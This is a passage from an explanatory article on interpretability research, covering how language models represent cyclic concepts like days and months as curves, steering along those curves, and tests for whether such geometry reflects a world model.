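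Reassembling the pieces is difficult. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features that point in similar directions. When Bhalla and colleagues tried this on features for days, colours and temperatures, it failed to separate the three groups. Grouping features by whether they are active together or exclude one another worked better, since features for Monday and Thursday, for example, are rarely active at the same time. This method recovered known curves, such as temperature, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still call it a workaround, because features with mixed meanings disrupt the grouping.

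They conclude that interpretability should treat whole curves and surfaces, rather than single directions, as its basic units. The Qwen experiment is a reason for caution, because the curve was easy to see but the comparison used straight directions. A tool that detects only curves or only directions could miss what the model uses.

### Steering along a curve

Steering means changing a model's vectors while it runs in order to change its output. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the model's state in a straight line. If the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line from one day to another cuts across the inside. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, so the point halfway between them is only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, which is equally far from every day.

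Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight paths with paths along a fitted curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from one day to the next in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces:

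| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this success is expected because the researchers fitted the curve through the average vector for each answer. A path along the curve from Monday to Thursday therefore passes near the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday".

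A test in the reverse direction is more informative. The researchers chose a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for internal vectors that would produce it. In the test with months, the vectors they found followed the curve with an *R*² of 0.75, compared with 0.32 for a straight line. In the test with ages, the *R*² values were only 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

The researchers show that position on the curve controls the answer, and they conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental". But they steered at layer 28, and Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds at layer 18. By layer 28, the curve represents a result the model has already calculated, so steering along it doesn't show how the model calculated that result.

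Steering along a straight path can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers with a mean of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100. The model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution of the list. The researchers then tried to steer the predicted mean from 300 to 500. A straight path reached 500 but made the predictions much more spread out, while a path along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved method has the greatest advantage on data sets where the model's vectors curve most.

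Finding the curve can be useful for controlling a model, whatever the curve's origin. But to explain the model's behaviour, a researcher still has to find out what produced the curve and which later steps depend on it.

### Checking a new circle

Suppose a researcher plots a model's vectors for the twelve zodiac signs and finds that they form a circle, in order from Aries to Pisces.

The first check is whether the order could have arisen by chance. Twelve signs can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million different orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so the right order is very unlikely to appear by accident. The seven days of the week have only 360 orders. Plotting every pair of the five strongest components in each of 26 layers produces 260 plots. If these were independent plots of random vectors, the chance of finding the days in order at least once would be about 51 per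 cent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but a fair baseline should still shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search.

The second check uses word counts. The researcher calculates word vectors from M*, preferably using text like the model's training data, and compares their Gram matrix with the model's. "Cancer" will cause the same trouble as "May", because it is also a disease. If the same circle appears in both, the model needs no special mechanism to produce it. Nava and Wyart made this kind of comparison for category trees.

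For the zodiac, co-occurrence counts might not predict a circle, because many texts list the signs in order from Aries to Pisces. With the window that Karkada and colleagues use, such a list adds 16 to the total for Aries and Taurus, which are adjacent, but only 6 to the total for Aries and Pisces, which are eleven words apart. If lists were the only source of co-occurrence, the signs would form an open curve with Aries and Pisces at its ends. A closed circle in the model would then need another source, such as words for the dates and seasons associated with the signs. Vectors calculated from the full vocabulary would show whether those words are enough to close the curve.

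The third check uses a kernel, which must be fitted to the counts in the text and not to the model's own vectors. The kernel predicts the sizes of the faster waves as well as the order of the signs. Suppose it predicts that the twice-around circle is 0.58 times the size of the main one, but in the model that circle is only 0.2 times the size. The counts would then explain the order of the signs but not why the model's circle is so flat, which would be the part worth investigating.

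None of these checks concerns use, so the last step is to intervene. The researcher needs a task that depends on the order, such as "Three signs after Leo comes", and has to confirm that the model can do it. Moving Leo to Gemini's place on the circle should then change the answer from Scorpio to Virgo. Three comparisons help to interpret the result:

- Making a change of the same size in a random plane shows how much any disturbance affects the answers.
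- Replacing the whole vector shows the largest effect to expect.
- Removing the circle and leaving the rest of the vector alone shows whether the model can manage without it.

The last comparison matters because Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the vector. Their method shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, but the model might also store the information elsewhere. Even a clear effect doesn't show how the model calculates the answer. To test whether it calculates by rotation, a researcher could ask for the sign 3 places after Leo and the sign 15 places after it, then check whether the model's internal results differ.

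### Inherited shapes and world models

One could reply that a shape can be useful to a model whatever its origin. Llama's method of addition may fit Karkada and colleagues' suggestion that later abilities build on simple word statistics. The circles it uses have the same periods as the waves that Fu and colleagues found in word-embedding models, which do no arithmetic, so Llama may have learned to compute with a pattern already present in the text. If so, Llama uses an inherited shape to calculate, although that shape is the decimal pattern of numbers and not the circle of months.

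The same reply applies to world models. If the months form a circle because real seasons affect what people write about, a system that recovers the circle from word counts has recovered a fact about the calendar, even though its only input was text. On this view, it is a mistake to contrast "mere statistics" with a world model, because a world model could consist of such statistics.

Whether a geometric shape is evidence of a world model depends on what a world model has to do. If it only has to match the structure of the world, vectors calculated from Wikipedia already contain a small world model of the calendar. That requirement is weak, since GPT-2 meets it and still can't work out which month comes four months after January. If a world model must also support answers to new questions, the evidence has to come from the language model's behaviour.

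The two views also differ where text doesn't reflect the world accurately. For example, GPT-2 spaces the years unevenly, which may reflect how people write about the past rather than the calendar. But a distorted or missing shape doesn't show that a model lacks the facts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that gpt-oss-120b gives accurate star coordinates even though its representations of the stars hardly form a sphere.

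A more direct test would be to move one city on a model's internal map, such as Madrid to Stockholm's position, and then ask the model several questions about that city. If the model now gives Madrid a colder climate, shorter winter days and a shorter flight to Helsinki, these answers all depend on the same map, which could reasonably be called a world model even if it came entirely from word counts. If only the model's answer about Madrid's latitude changes, the map is one stored fact among many.
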